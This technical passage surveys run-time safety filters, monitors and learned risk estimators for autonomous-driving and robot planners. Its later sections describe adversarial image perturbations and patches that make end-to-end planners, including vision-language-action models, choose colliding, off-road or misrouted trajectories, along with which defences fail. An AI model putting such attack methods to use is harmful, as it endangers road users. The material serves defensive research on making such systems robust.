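Brüdigam and colleagues also warn that control can switch back and forth between the two planners if the stochastic planner repeatedly makes an aggressive move and the backup planner then corrects it. They avoided this by making the stochastic planner less aggressive. With a learned planner, engineers might have to retrain the network or leave the backup planner in control for longer.

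The checker needs scene data that an end-to-end network may not provide. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) recommends that a run-time safeguard check the whole candidate trajectory, not just the next action, and evaluate safety rules using a trustworthy estimate of the world.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, put MPC on top of a learned driving planner, but without this kind of guarantee. Their network outputs waypoints, a map of obstacles and the probability that the car is on an ordinary stretch of road rather than at a junction. The controller minimizes deviation from the waypoints plus a penalty that grows as the car approaches an obstacle. When the network gives a junction a probability of 1, the obstacle penalty is three times as high as on an ordinary road, and the weight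 on following the waypoints is a third as high.

This lets the controller depart from a bad path, and the team reports the best performance on a benchmark of 42 routes in the CARLA driving simulator. However, obstacles only add a penalty to the controller's objective, so a large enough gain in other terms can outweigh it. The system also has no verified backup. The same network produces the waypoints and the obstacle map, so if it misses a vehicle, both may fail to account for it.

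### The smallest safe correction

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes "action projection", which corrects an unsafe action to the closest safe one, from action replacement. It also describes action masking, which lets the learning system choose only from safe actions. The motorway planner uses replacement. If its proposal leaves no backup, the car follows the stored inputs, even if a slightly smaller steering angle would have made the proposal safe.

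Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed a form of projection called the predictive safety filter. It searches for the input closest to the proposal that still leaves a backup. In the simplest version, the filter knows exactly how the system moves. Given a proposed input u_L, it solves:

minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖ over u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}

The solution must meet the following conditions:

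- x₀ = x(k): the plan starts from the current state.
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ): the model f gives each state from the previous state and input.
- xᵢ ∈ X and uᵢ ∈ U: every state is safe, and the machine can carry out every input.
- (xᵢ, uᵢ) ∈ Z: the plan stays where the model is reliable.
- x_N ∈ S: the plan ends in a set of states from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

Only the first input, u₀, appears in the quantity to minimise. The remaining inputs form the backup and can take any values that meet the conditions. If the proposal allows a backup, the minimum is zero and the filter applies the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes the proposal by the smallest amount that makes a backup possible.

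Suppose the driving planner proposes a quick move to the left that would leave the car with no backup. The motorway system applies its stored backup, which might brake the car in its lane. The predictive safety filter could instead allow a gentler move to the left. If even the gentlest move would leave no backup, the filter also has to keep the car in its lane.

When the problem has no solution over the full horizon, the filter shortens the horizon by one step. The rest of the previous backup is a solution to the shorter problem. The filter can repeat this until the system reaches the final safe set, where the known controller takes over. Safety follows by much the same induction as before. Unlike the motorway planner, the filter solves the shorter problem again and can still move the next input closer to the proposal.

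The full version allows for an uncertain model by tightening the limits further at each step of the plan, which leaves room for errors to accumulate. If the model is accurate enough and the first problem has a solution, the probability that the system stays within its limits at all times is at least a chosen value.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this version on a simulated pendulum, which a learner had to swing from hanging down to standing upright. The pendulum could swing at most 5 degrees past the upright position. With their settings, the limits on the backup trajectory were about 38% tighter at the last of 20 steps than at the start. After eight attempts, totalling about 30 seconds, the learner got the pendulum upright without a violation. The filter intervened less often as its model improved. Without the filter, the learner exceeded the limits.

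The same approach can correct a human driver's inputs. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tested a learned filter in a real car while a driver tried to race around an oval track. The filter mostly left the driver's steering and torque alone on the straights and adjusted them near bends and track edges. It slowed the car before turns and kept it on the track even when the driver failed to take a bend.

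Because it changes inputs as little as possible, the filter usually corrects an input to a value on the boundary of the set it classifies as safe, which leaves little room for error. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model can leave the filter with no solution. They add a second optimisation that relaxes the limits so that a solution always exists, and then guides the system back to states where the original filter works. The system may violate its limits on the way.

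A small correction now can also require larger ones later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate how much future intervention each choice will require. In 100 collision-avoidance tests, this method reduced the average intervention effort by about 50% compared with a conventional filter that considers only the present. The paper's theory does not guarantee an improvement in every case.

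The choice of backup affects what either kind of checker accepts. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three such methods and notes that they assess a proposal using the backup manoeuvre. If the backup can only brake, the checker may reject a proposal that would have been safe with a later steering move. A wider choice of backups reduces this problem but makes the search harder.

Closeness is also difficult to define when a planner suggests several trajectories. A path halfway between one that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right leads straight into the obstacle. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) therefore compares the filtered trajectory with the whole probability distribution of the planner's suggestions. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, while enforcing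 the safety limits.

### Correction layers on learned policies

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) makes small forward and sideways corrections to a learned planner's trajectories. In one hazardous scenario from real driving data, it intervened three times and returned control to the original planner after 9.9 seconds. Unlike a verified backup, it relied on learned estimates of future safety to determine when to intervene.

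A larger test comes from robot arms. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a safety layer called AEGIS to a vision-language-action model without retraining it. The model proposes a movement for the robot's hand, and AEGIS finds the closest movement that satisfies a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the robot may approach danger:

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

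Here u_VLA is the model's proposal and h is the distance between two ellipsoids, one enclosing the hand and the other the obstacle. When h is 10 centimetres, it may shrink at no more than 1 m/s, and at 1 centimetre the limit is 0.1 m/s. If the robot starts at a safe distance and always obeys the limit, the distance never reaches zero. Unlike the predictive safety filter, AEGIS does not calculate a backup trajectory.

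AEGIS first uses a vision-language model to identify the object most likely to get in the way, based on the instruction and an image of the scene. An object detector locates the object in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints provide its position and shape. AEGIS then fits an ellipsoid around the measured points.

Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks. Each task has a version with the obstacle near the target and another with it in the robot's path. They ran each version 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. The baseline was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, without the safety layer.

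| Movement allowed | Policy | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Position only | π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Position and rotation | π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The safety layer usually helped the robot complete its task as well as avoid collisions, because it stopped the robot from knocking over objects that then blocked its view or path. But in the longest tasks, with both position and rotation allowed, the completion rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The team observed that corrections could move the robot into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where it behaved erratically. The correction itself took only 0.356 milliseconds per step.

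Even without an attacker, the robot using AEGIS collided with something in 31.1% of the runs that allowed rotation. The safety proof assumes that the ellipsoids completely enclose the hand and the obstacle. In practice, AEGIS sometimes chose the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position, or underestimated its size after removing too many measured points. AEGIS also protected only the hand, so other parts of the arm could still hit something.

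Other filters failed when their safety conditions were too weak. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) describes one that tries several steering changes in a short simulation and applies the acceptable one closest to the proposal. In normal runs it had almost no effect, and the average path error was 0.386 metres with the filter and 0.387 metres without it. When the vehicle started as much as 4.2 metres off the path, the filter intervened often but could not prevent every departure from the permitted corridor. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), a filter with a learned barrier function overrode inputs that it judged unsafe, but the controller stayed safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs.

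## Generative adversarial networks and learned risk estimates

Reachable sets cover every movement that the assumed limits allow, including many that drivers almost never make. A network trained on recorded traffic can estimate what each driver will probably do, so a checker can reject only trajectories that conflict with likely movements. This makes the checker less cautious, but safety depends on how well the network handles rare and dangerous behaviour.

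### How CSP-GAN-LSTM forecasts traffic

Dejian Meng and colleagues present the predictor CSP-GAN-LSTM in *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction based Predictive Collision Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving*. "GAN" here stands for graph attention network, but other predictors use adversarial training. *Collision Risk Assessment of Lane-Changing Vehicles* (2025) cites one of these, GACNet, which combines a generative adversarial network with graph attention.

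CSP-GAN-LSTM uses long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. An encoder reads the recent movements of the surrounding vehicles and condenses them into lists of numbers. A decoder then turns these into a sequence of future positions. At each step t, an LSTM updates its memory c and its output h:

cₜ = gₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ, hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

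The values g, i and o lie between 0 and 1, and the network learns from the data how to set them. They control, respectively, how much of the old memory stays, how much of the new information c̃ enters, and how much of the result reaches the output. The memory can record a slow sideways drift over several seconds, which a single measurement of position and speed might not reveal.

If the encoder handled each vehicle separately, the forecast would ignore how drivers react to one another. Social-LSTM, an earlier network for pedestrians, addressed this by pooling the LSTM outputs of people near each other. Deo and Trivedi adapted the idea to traffic with convolutional social pooling, the "CSP" in the name. According to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), their method places the vehicles' outputs on a spatial grid and applies convolutions, small filters that slide across the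 grid and respond to local patterns. The grid preserves the vehicles' relative positions, so the network can distinguish a car just ahead from one just behind.

A small filter covers only a few neighbouring cells at a time. CSP-GAN-LSTM therefore uses social pooling for nearby vehicles and graph attention for distant ones. A standard graph attention layer updates the numbers hᵢ that describe vehicle i as follows:

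hᵢ′ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ

W is a learned matrix, and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each vehicle i. If a lorry starts to brake, its weight can rise and affect the forecast for a car several vehicles behind it.

### From a forecast to a risk score

The network only forecasts the motion of other vehicles. A separate step compares each forecast with the automated car's own candidate trajectory, which makes the method useful for output moderation. This step calculates the time to collision (TTC) and a minimal distance margin, which measures how close the two trajectories come. A risk function that varies continuously over time then combines both measures.

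In the earlier example, a car travels at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind another at 25 m/s. At constant speeds the TTC is 8 seconds. If the network forecasts that the car ahead will brake at 4 m/s², the TTC falls to 3.4 seconds. If the forecast covers only three seconds, it contains no collision, so TTC would not reveal the danger, but the distance margin would, because the gap shrinks to 7 metres.

Meng and colleagues report that their model forecasts positions more accurately than earlier models on two public highway datasets, and they demonstrate the risk function in simulations of typical highway scenarios. According to Srinivasan (2021), the most common measure of accuracy is the root mean square error (RMSE), which squares the distances between forecast and actual positions, averages them and takes the square root. Ordinary driving dominates that average, so more accurate forecasts do not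 necessarily lead to better warnings.

Suppose a predictor is wrong by 0.5 metres in 99% of cases and by 10 metres in the dangerous 1%. Its RMSE is 1.12 metres. A new version that cuts the ordinary error to 0.3 metres but raises the error in dangerous cases to 10.5 metres has a lower RMSE, 1.09 metres, even though it would be worse for a checker.

To use the risk function as a checker, an engineer has to add a threshold above which the checker rejects a trajectory. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous trajectories but also rejects more safe ones. Choosing a value requires recordings or simulations that include collisions and near misses, because ordinary traffic shows only how often the checker would reject safe trajectories.

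The checker also needs a fallback for when every candidate exceeds the threshold. The least risky candidate may still be dangerous, and a backup chosen with the same forecast would repeat any error in it. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (2023) describes a monitoring design, the "dependability cage", that assigns the fallback to a separate component. This component receives reports from two monitors and must bring a faulty system to a safe state.

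### A classifier of human lane changes

Yurtsever and colleagues trained a network to recognise danger directly from video, without forecasting any trajectories. They used 860 clips, each about ten seconds long, of lane changes on an expressway in Nagoya, Japan. A front-facing camera recorded the clips as eleven drivers followed the same route in a test vehicle. Ten people watched the clips and rated the risk from 1 to 5. The team normalised each person's ratings, averaged them and labelled the riskiest 5% of clips as risky, which gave 43 risky lane changes and 817 safe ones.

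With so few risky examples, a network was unlikely to learn both what vehicles look like and how a dangerous lane change unfolds. The team therefore used Mask R-CNN, a network already trained to outline objects in images, to colour cars cyan and trucks magenta. They then took frames at regular intervals from each clip. A convolutional network extracted features from each coloured frame, and an LSTM combined the features to classify the clip as safe or risky.

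The best version used 50 frames per clip and reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.937, so a randomly chosen risky clip has about a 94% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Networks with an LSTM outperformed otherwise similar networks that processed single frames in all but one comparison, which suggests that using movement over time helped.

An AUC measures how well the classifier ranks clips, but a checker has to accept or reject. If a threshold caught 90% of the risky clips in this dataset and flagged 15% of the safe ones, the classifier would correctly flag about 39 clips and wrongly flag about 123, so about three out of four rejections would be unnecessary. That proportion would be higher in traffic where fewer than 5% of lane changes are risky.

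The score of 0.937 may also be slightly optimistic. The team tested 18 network designs and reported the best number of frames for each. They used tenfold cross-validation, which tests on a different tenth of the clips each time, so each test contained only about four risky clips.

Such a classifier would be hard to use as a filter for a planner's proposals, partly because its labels record how dangerous a lane change looked compared with others in the dataset, not whether it nearly caused a crash. The riskiest 5% of lane changes by eleven very careful drivers would still be labeled risky.

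The camera also faces forwards. In the motorway example, the planner proposes to pull out ahead of a faster car coming up in the left lane. That car makes the manoeuvre dangerous, but it would be out of view for both the raters and the classifier.

The classifier could judge a lane change before it ends by using only the opening frames, but 50 frames spread over ten seconds include only ten from the first two seconds, and by then the car is already changing lanes. A video model could instead generate the frames that the camera would record if the car followed the proposal. The classifier would then judge generated images, and the risk estimate would not account for any vehicle missing from them.

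A planner's mistakes may also differ from those of human drivers, and false inputs may lead it to produce manoeuvres that none of the eleven drivers made. Searching through many proposals makes it more likely that a dangerous one passes. If the classifier misses 10% of dangerous trajectories and the planner proposes 20 dangerous ones, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%, assuming independent errors. Re-ranking by the classifier's score would then favour the trajectories it misclassifies.

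### A discriminator that monitors steering

A generative adversarial network contains a possible checker, because its discriminator learns to tell real examples from artificial ones. Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy*, used one to monitor the steering of a small unmanned ground vehicle. The generator G receives a camera image x and random noise z, and produces a steering command. The discriminator D receives an image and a command u, and outputs an "energy" that should be low for suitable commands and high for unsuitable ones. The two networks minimise these losses:

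L_D = D(u, x) + max(0, m − D(G(z), x)), L_G = D(G(z), x)

The discriminator reduces its loss by assigning low energy to the human driver's command and high energy to the generator's. Once the energy of the generator's command exceeds the margin m, raising it further does not reduce the loss. The generator is trained to produce commands with low energy, which gives the discriminator increasingly realistic examples to reject.

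After training, the monitor uses only the discriminator. It calculates the energy of evenly spaced steering values for the current image and finds the value with the lowest energy. If the controller's command is too far from that value, the monitor reports an anomaly.

To test the monitor, a human driver turned right too late in one run and left too early in another, hitting a wall each time. These steering commands, which the team presented as the controller's output, were far from the lowest-energy value. In examples of normal driving, in a corridor and on public roads, the human driver's command was close to the lowest-energy value. Patel and colleagues plot individual manoeuvres rather than reporting detection and false-alarm rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the monitor would be over a long journey.

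The energy is the squared difference between the proposed command and one that the discriminator predicts from the image. The monitor is therefore a second steering system that raises an alarm when the two commands differ. A car behind a slow lorry can safely stay in its lane or pull out, but this monitor predicts only one command and may flag the other. It also checks steering at a single moment, so it cannot detect whether the car will be able to stop three seconds later.

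The team mentions sensor attacks as a possible cause of anomalies, but it tested wrong commands rather than altered images. An altered image would reach both the controller and the monitor, so the alarm would work only if the image affected their steering predictions differently.

A companion monitor checks whether the vehicle follows the controller's commands. A video-prediction network generates the next camera frame for each of 15 possible steering commands. The monitor finds the generated frame most similar to the real one and compares that frame's command with the one the controller sent. On a slippery floor, for example, the camera may show the vehicle going straight after a command to turn. Such a monitor could detect that a car is not following its backup trajectory, but only after the car has started to deviate.

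### Correcting false obstacle positions

A generator can also help defend a planner by repairing its inputs. In *Robust motion planning for mobile robots under attacks against obstacle localization*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) developed ObsGAN-DRL for robots that receive false positions for surrounding obstacles, including other moving robots. An attacker might interfere with the robot's sensors, alter messages between robots or take over a robot and make it report a false position. The robot always applies the generator's correction, so it does not need to detect an attack first.

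For each obstacle, the generator receives the previous position and velocity together with the newly reported position, and estimates the true position. A planner trained by reinforcement learning then uses the estimates to choose the robot's velocity. The discriminator learns to distinguish real sequences z, which contain a previous position, a velocity and a true new position, from sequences z̃ that contain the generator's estimate:

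- The discriminator maximises E[log D(z)] + E[log(1 − D(z̃))], where D is its estimated probability that a sequence is real.
- The generator minimises E[log(1 − D(z̃))] plus the average distance between z and z̃.

The distance term is needed because, without it, the generator could pass the discriminator with any plausible movement, even one whose positions are wrong.

Wu and colleagues trained the networks on about 1.06 million simulated samples. They then tested two attacks, one that added random errors to every obstacle's position and one that replaced the positions with random values. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision in scenes with one to ten obstacles. Each condition had 12,000 test cases.

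| Attack | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| Random error added | 68.3% | 95.5% |
| Position replaced | 52.2% | 96.3% |

The correction prevents most of the collisions that the attacks cause, but it raises the collision rate from 1.2% to 4.5% when there is no attack. At these rates, it reduces collisions overall only if added errors affect more than about 11% of journeys or replaced positions affect more than about 7%. With 11 to 14 obstacles, the correction lowers the success rate without an attack from 82.1% to 66.8%. Turning it on only during an attack would avoid this drop in performance, but would require the attack detector that the team wanted to do without.

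During training, the team replaced every reported position with a random value unrelated to the true one, so the generator could learn nothing useful from the reported positions. Its best strategy was to estimate the new position from the previous position and velocity. The results fit this explanation, since the success rate with correction is no higher when the reported positions are accurate.

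This strategy works as long as the starting position and the velocities are correct. In the tests, the attacks began at the fifth time step and left the velocities unchanged. Each estimate starts from the previous one, so if an attacker falsified a velocity by 1 m/s, the error would grow by about 0.25 metres at every step. After three steps it would be about 0.75 metres, more than the 0.6-metre safety distance between the centres of the robot and an obstacle.

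ObsGAN-DRL also did much better than two standard methods for estimating positions from noisy data. Under added errors, the robot succeeded in 69.4% of runs with a Kalman filter and 59.6% with a particle filter. The Kalman filter combines a motion forecast with each new measurement, weighting them by their assumed reliability. If engineers set the assumed measurement error very high, the filter would also rely mainly on its forecast, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

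The correction still worked when the team changed the distribution of the random errors, and it also helped two other planners. ORCA, a conventional collision-avoidance method, improved from 17.2% to 90.8% under added errors. The team demonstrated the correction with three drones in a realistic simulator but did not test it on physical robots. They acknowledge that real attacks may differ from their training data.

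ObsGAN-DRL is a form of input moderation because no component checks the velocity the planner chooses. A checker could use the same corrected positions, but any error in the correction would then affect both the planner and the checker.

### Newer predictors and risk estimates

Researchers have since adopted newer network designs and paid more attention to dangerous situations. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) criticises most earlier studies for considering only normal driving and neglecting imminent collisions. Its network learns to predict both risk and trajectories, and its forecasts are meant to cover different risk levels and destinations. *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios* (2024) used the DeepAccident dataset to test normal and accident scenes separately. It reports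 improvements over earlier methods of at least 28.9% in normal scenes and 26.5% in accident scenes. Separate figures are more useful than a single average to someone designing a checker.

The predictor in *Collision Risk Assessment of Lane-Changing Vehicles* replaces the LSTM encoder with a transformer, which can compare all past time steps directly. It keeps graph attention for interactions between vehicles. It predicts a two-dimensional normal distribution for each future position instead of a single point. The method uses these distributions to calculate the probability and intensity of a collision at each moment, then combines them into one risk index for the whole forecast. Two trajectories with the same collision probability can therefore receive different scores if one would lead to a harder impact.

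On highD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic, the predictor had a lower RMSE than an earlier model that combined a transformer with graph attention. The reduction was 0.02 metres at three seconds ahead, 0.12 metres at four seconds and 0.26 metres at five. In high-risk lane changes, the new index gave a warning 0.4 to 0.6 seconds earlier, in which time a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 12 to 18 metres. Because the gain in position accuracy is tiny at three seconds, it would help a planner deciding whether to start a lane change more than it would help a checker with a two-second horizon.

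Other work builds risk into the predictor itself. *Minds on the Move* (2025) gives its network indicators of perceived risk and of how that risk is changing. *From Cues to Horizons* (2026) uses two risk fields, one based on the distance between vehicles and the other on how their relative motion could lead to a collision. When a car cuts in, the distance-based risk may still be moderate while the motion-based risk is already high. The network learns the parameters of the distance-based field during training, so the measure of risk adapts to improve forecast accuracy, not necessarily to separate safe proposals from dangerous ones.

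*Segment-Based Trajectory Prediction and Risk Assessment for RSU-assisted CAVs at Signalized Intersections* (Cao, Shangguan and colleagues, 2025) proposes sharing prediction between the car and roadside units, because a car's own equipment may not be enough at a busy junction. A roadside sensor could detect a vehicle hidden from the car and would give the checker information independent of the car's cameras. The car would then depend on the roadside unit and the radio link being trustworthy.

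### Less caution or a guarantee

The main argument for learned estimates is that worst-case checks reject too much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* that reachability methods can be so conservative that they report risks where none exist. In the earlier example, the reachable set of the car ahead is 28 metres long after two seconds. A forecast whose error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre would place the car within a stretch of about 6.6 metres with 99.9% probability. A checker that used this stretch would leave far more of the road available, provided the distribution was correct.

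Learned forecasts can also account for how drivers respond to one another. When a car merges into dense traffic, the driver behind usually slows down a little. The reachable set still includes the possibility that this driver accelerates, so it may leave no gap to merge into. A model trained on many merges can predict that a gap will probably open. The safety of the merge then depends on the other driver cooperating, whereas a worst-case check requires a trajectory that is safe even if the driver does not.

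Testing alone is a weak substitute for a guarantee. Even if the lane-change classifier had caught all 43 risky clips, that result would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 7% at 95% confidence. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent dangerous lane changes without a miss, and the result would apply only to situations like those tested. An attacker can look for situations the network gets wrong, so a low average miss rate does not limit how often an attack succeeds.

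Worst-case checks also depend on assumptions, such as a maximum braking rate or a limit on sensor error, but these are explicit, and an engineer can test whether they hold on a particular road. A learned forecast has no comparable list of conditions under which it is reliable.

A planner can use learned estimates without giving up the guarantee if the chosen trajectory must also pass a worst-case check. The learned score would rank the candidates, and the car would follow the best one only if it left a verified backup trajectory. An error in the score could then make the car slow or indecisive, but could not make it follow a trajectory that fails the backup check. The car would still miss some gaps that are safe according to the learned forecast, because the backup check would reject them.

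## When the attack misleads the planner but not the checker

Output moderation is most likely to work when an attack changes the planner's choice but leaves the checker's scene data correct. For example, an attacker might alter the images from the front camera while the checker locates other vehicles with radar and lidar. The checker then has the data it needs to detect that the planner's proposed trajectory is dangerous.

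### How a small change alters the selection

Many recent end-to-end planners choose from a fixed set of candidate trajectories:

1. A network converts the camera images into features, which are numbers describing the surroundings as laid out from above.
2. The planner loads its candidates. One planner has 20 and another has 16,384.
3. One or more further networks, called scoring heads, use the features to give each candidate a score.
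4. The planner outputs the candidate with the highest score.

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) point out that the planners they studied do not separately test the highest-scoring trajectory against the positions of other vehicles or the limits of the car. The scoring head is therefore the only check between the camera image and the car's motion.

Suppose the planner scores "stay behind the lorry" at 0.81 and "pull out" at 0.79. If an altered image lowers the first score by 0.011 and raises the second by 0.011, the order reverses and the car changes lanes. In general, an attack that can change any score by at most e can reverse the order of two candidates only if their scores differ by less than 2e. The attacker succeeds if any unsafe candidate near the top of the ranking moves into first place.

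Bouzidi and colleagues derive a similar limit from the sensitivity of the scoring head, and they treat a large enough change in the features as sufficient to switch the selection. But the sensitivity only limits how much a score can change, so the formula can rule out a switch but can't guarantee one. They also call the gaps between scores small in practice without reporting any measurements. Their attack's success rate is better evidence than this derivation.

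### Attacks on four planners

The team attacked DiffusionDrive, which refines its 20 candidate trajectories in two steps before scoring them, and three versions of the GTRS planner. GTRS-DP scores candidates by how well they imitate recorded driving. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense add scoring heads that predict collisions, road departures and time to collision. The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. NAVSIM simulates each proposed trajectory and compares it with the recorded positions of other road users and a map of the road.

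In the main experiment, the attacker had full access to the planner and could change each pixel of the front camera's image by about 3% of the brightness range. The side camera images stayed the same. The table shows how often the chosen trajectory caused a collision or left the road.

| Planner | Candidates | Collisions without attack | Collisions under attack | Road departures without attack | Road departures under attack |
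|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0% | 38.4% | 2.0% | 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% | 50.7% | 3.5% | 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% | 45.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% | 25.8% | 1.0% | 10.5% |

The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but in its results that figure is the road-departure rate of GTRS-DP.

GTRS-Aug has scoring heads for collisions and road departures, but it still failed in almost half of the cases. Those heads use the same altered features as the rest of the planner, so the attack can mislead them too. A learned risk score inside the planner therefore can't replace a checker with its own data. GTRS-Dense has the same kind of safety heads and did much better, even though its larger set of candidates should give the attacker more near-ties to exploit. The number of candidates alone evidently doesn't determine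 how easy a planner is to attack.

The attack also had to be designed to cause unsafe driving. When the team instead chose pixel changes of the same size only to disturb the features as much as possible, DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at 1.0%. A developer who tested the planner with general image noise could easily conclude that it was robust.

Bouzidi and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the main attack, but they count any fall in a trajectory's benchmark score as a success. By that measure, even a patch of random colours succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases, although it changed average scores by less than 1%. The collision and road-departure rates are more informative.

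A patch designed for the attack did less damage than the pixel changes. The team pasted it into the recorded images on the back of a nearby vehicle, at half the vehicle's width and height. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6% and GTRS-Aug's from 2.6% to 9.1%, but GTRS-DP's rose only from 9.3% to 10.7%. Road departures hardly changed. The team did not print the patch or drive a car past it, so these figures are weak evidence of its effect on a real road.

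### The remedy nobody tested

Bouzidi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

- Make the image network less sensitive, so that a small change in the pixels causes only a small change in the features.
- Use fewer refinement steps or make them tolerate altered features, because each step uses the features again and can enlarge the error.
- Train the scoring heads to leave larger gaps between the scores of competing candidates.
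- Put a geometric and kinematic check, with no learned parts, between the scoring head and the car's controls.

The first three can make the planner's trajectories worse because they restrict the properties that let it represent many kinds of driving. The fourth, output moderation, leaves the planner unchanged. The team proposed this check but did not test it. They say it requires "a reliable geometric oracle" while the car is driving, meaning a trustworthy source for the positions of objects and road edges.

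NAVSIM's scoring program has such a source, because it uses the recorded positions of other road users, including where they went next. A checker with the same data would detect every collision in the table by definition. A checker in a real car does not have other drivers' future positions, so it would either miss some of these collisions or also reject some safe trajectories.

The team tested only three defences, all input filters that changed the colours, smoothed the image or added noise. Smoothing reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack from 44.3% to 27.2%. No filter reduced GTRS-DP's rate of 54.1% by even one percentage point.

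### Errors that build up along a route

NAVSIM evaluates one short trajectory at a time. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) also let the attacked planner drive, so each bad decision affected the starting point for the next. They attacked SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and TransFuser, which combines camera images with lidar.

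In tests on single images, the attack moved SimLingo's planned positions by an average of 3.4 metres in daytime scenes. For TransFuser, the average was 3.7 metres in complex traffic and 4.9 metres in ordinary traffic. These shifts are about the width of a lane or more, but the averages do not separate sideways movement from a change in speed. A 3.4-metre shift may be harmless if the plan only ends short, but dangerous if it ends to the left, in oncoming traffic. The collision rates in *Off the Rails* are therefore easier to interpret.

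Without an attack, SimLingo completed all ten simulated routes. When the attack altered one image in ten, SimLingo completed an average of 17% of each route, with 1.5 collisions per route and an average off-road rate of 40%. Its distance from the intended route kept growing until it passed 10 metres. A checker that rejected the first bad trajectories could prevent much of this, since the car would never reach the positions where the later errors started.

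The attack misled TransFuser by changing only the camera images, even though TransFuser also uses lidar. A network that merges camera and lidar data can still be misled through one of them. A checker benefits from lidar only if it compares the trajectory with the lidar measurements separately.

A checker could instead run a different network on the same camera images. Zeng and colleagues tested whether images designed to mislead one planner also mislead another. Images made for TransFuser caused SimLingo to fail in 47% of cases, while those made for SimLingo caused TransFuser to fail in 13%. Bouzidi and colleagues found that attacks transferred weakly among versions of GTRS, which share an image network, and almost never between DiffusionDrive and GTRS. A second network may well stay correct when the first is misled, but a 47% failure rate is too high for a safety argument to depend on that.

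### What a geometric check would catch

A checker that receives the true scene can reject a trajectory that would cause a collision. If it also knows where the road ends and where the car is, it can reject a trajectory that leaves the road. At least 60% of GTRS-DP's trajectories under attack failed one of these two tests.

GTRS-DP's rate of wrong-way driving also rose, from 0.6% to 42.2%. On an empty road, only a traffic-rule test with a map of lane directions would catch this.

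Choosing from a fixed set can also produce a trajectory the car cannot follow. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s and the altered scores favour a candidate suited to slow traffic, whose first position is 2.5 metres ahead after half a second. To get there on time, the car would have to brake at 80 m/s², about nine times what tyres can manage on a dry road. The same candidate would be drivable at 5 m/s. A kinematic check can reject it using only the car's speed and limits, so the check works even without information about the surroundings.

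A checker designed to prevent crashes would pass harsh braking that is within the car's limits. Braking suddenly when the road ahead is clear causes no collision in front, although it may surprise the driver behind. Under attack, the share of GTRS-Dense's trajectories that broke the benchmark's comfort limits rose from 0.9% to 43.3%. Another attack, which Zeng and colleagues tried for comparison, brought SimLingo to a standstill on all ten routes without a collision, so the checker would pass those trajectories too.

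With the GTRS planners, a checker that rejects a trajectory could also fall back on a safe one from the planner's candidate set. The candidates do not depend on the camera image, so the safe ones are still in the set during an attack. But if the checker used the planner's ranking to choose among them, the scores altered by the attack would determine its choice.

### A safe path to the wrong place

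Suppose the car in the motorway example is meant to continue for another 20 kilometres, but an attack makes its planner favour the next exit. The car moves into the exit lane with plenty of room and slows down for the bend. Each proposed trajectory avoids the other vehicles' reachable sets, stays on the road and leaves enough distance to stop, so the checker accepts them all, even though they take the car off its intended route.

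The safety proof for a backup planner places no condition on the car's destination. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used the JackZebra patches to divert a simulated car to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes, while it otherwise drove much as usual.

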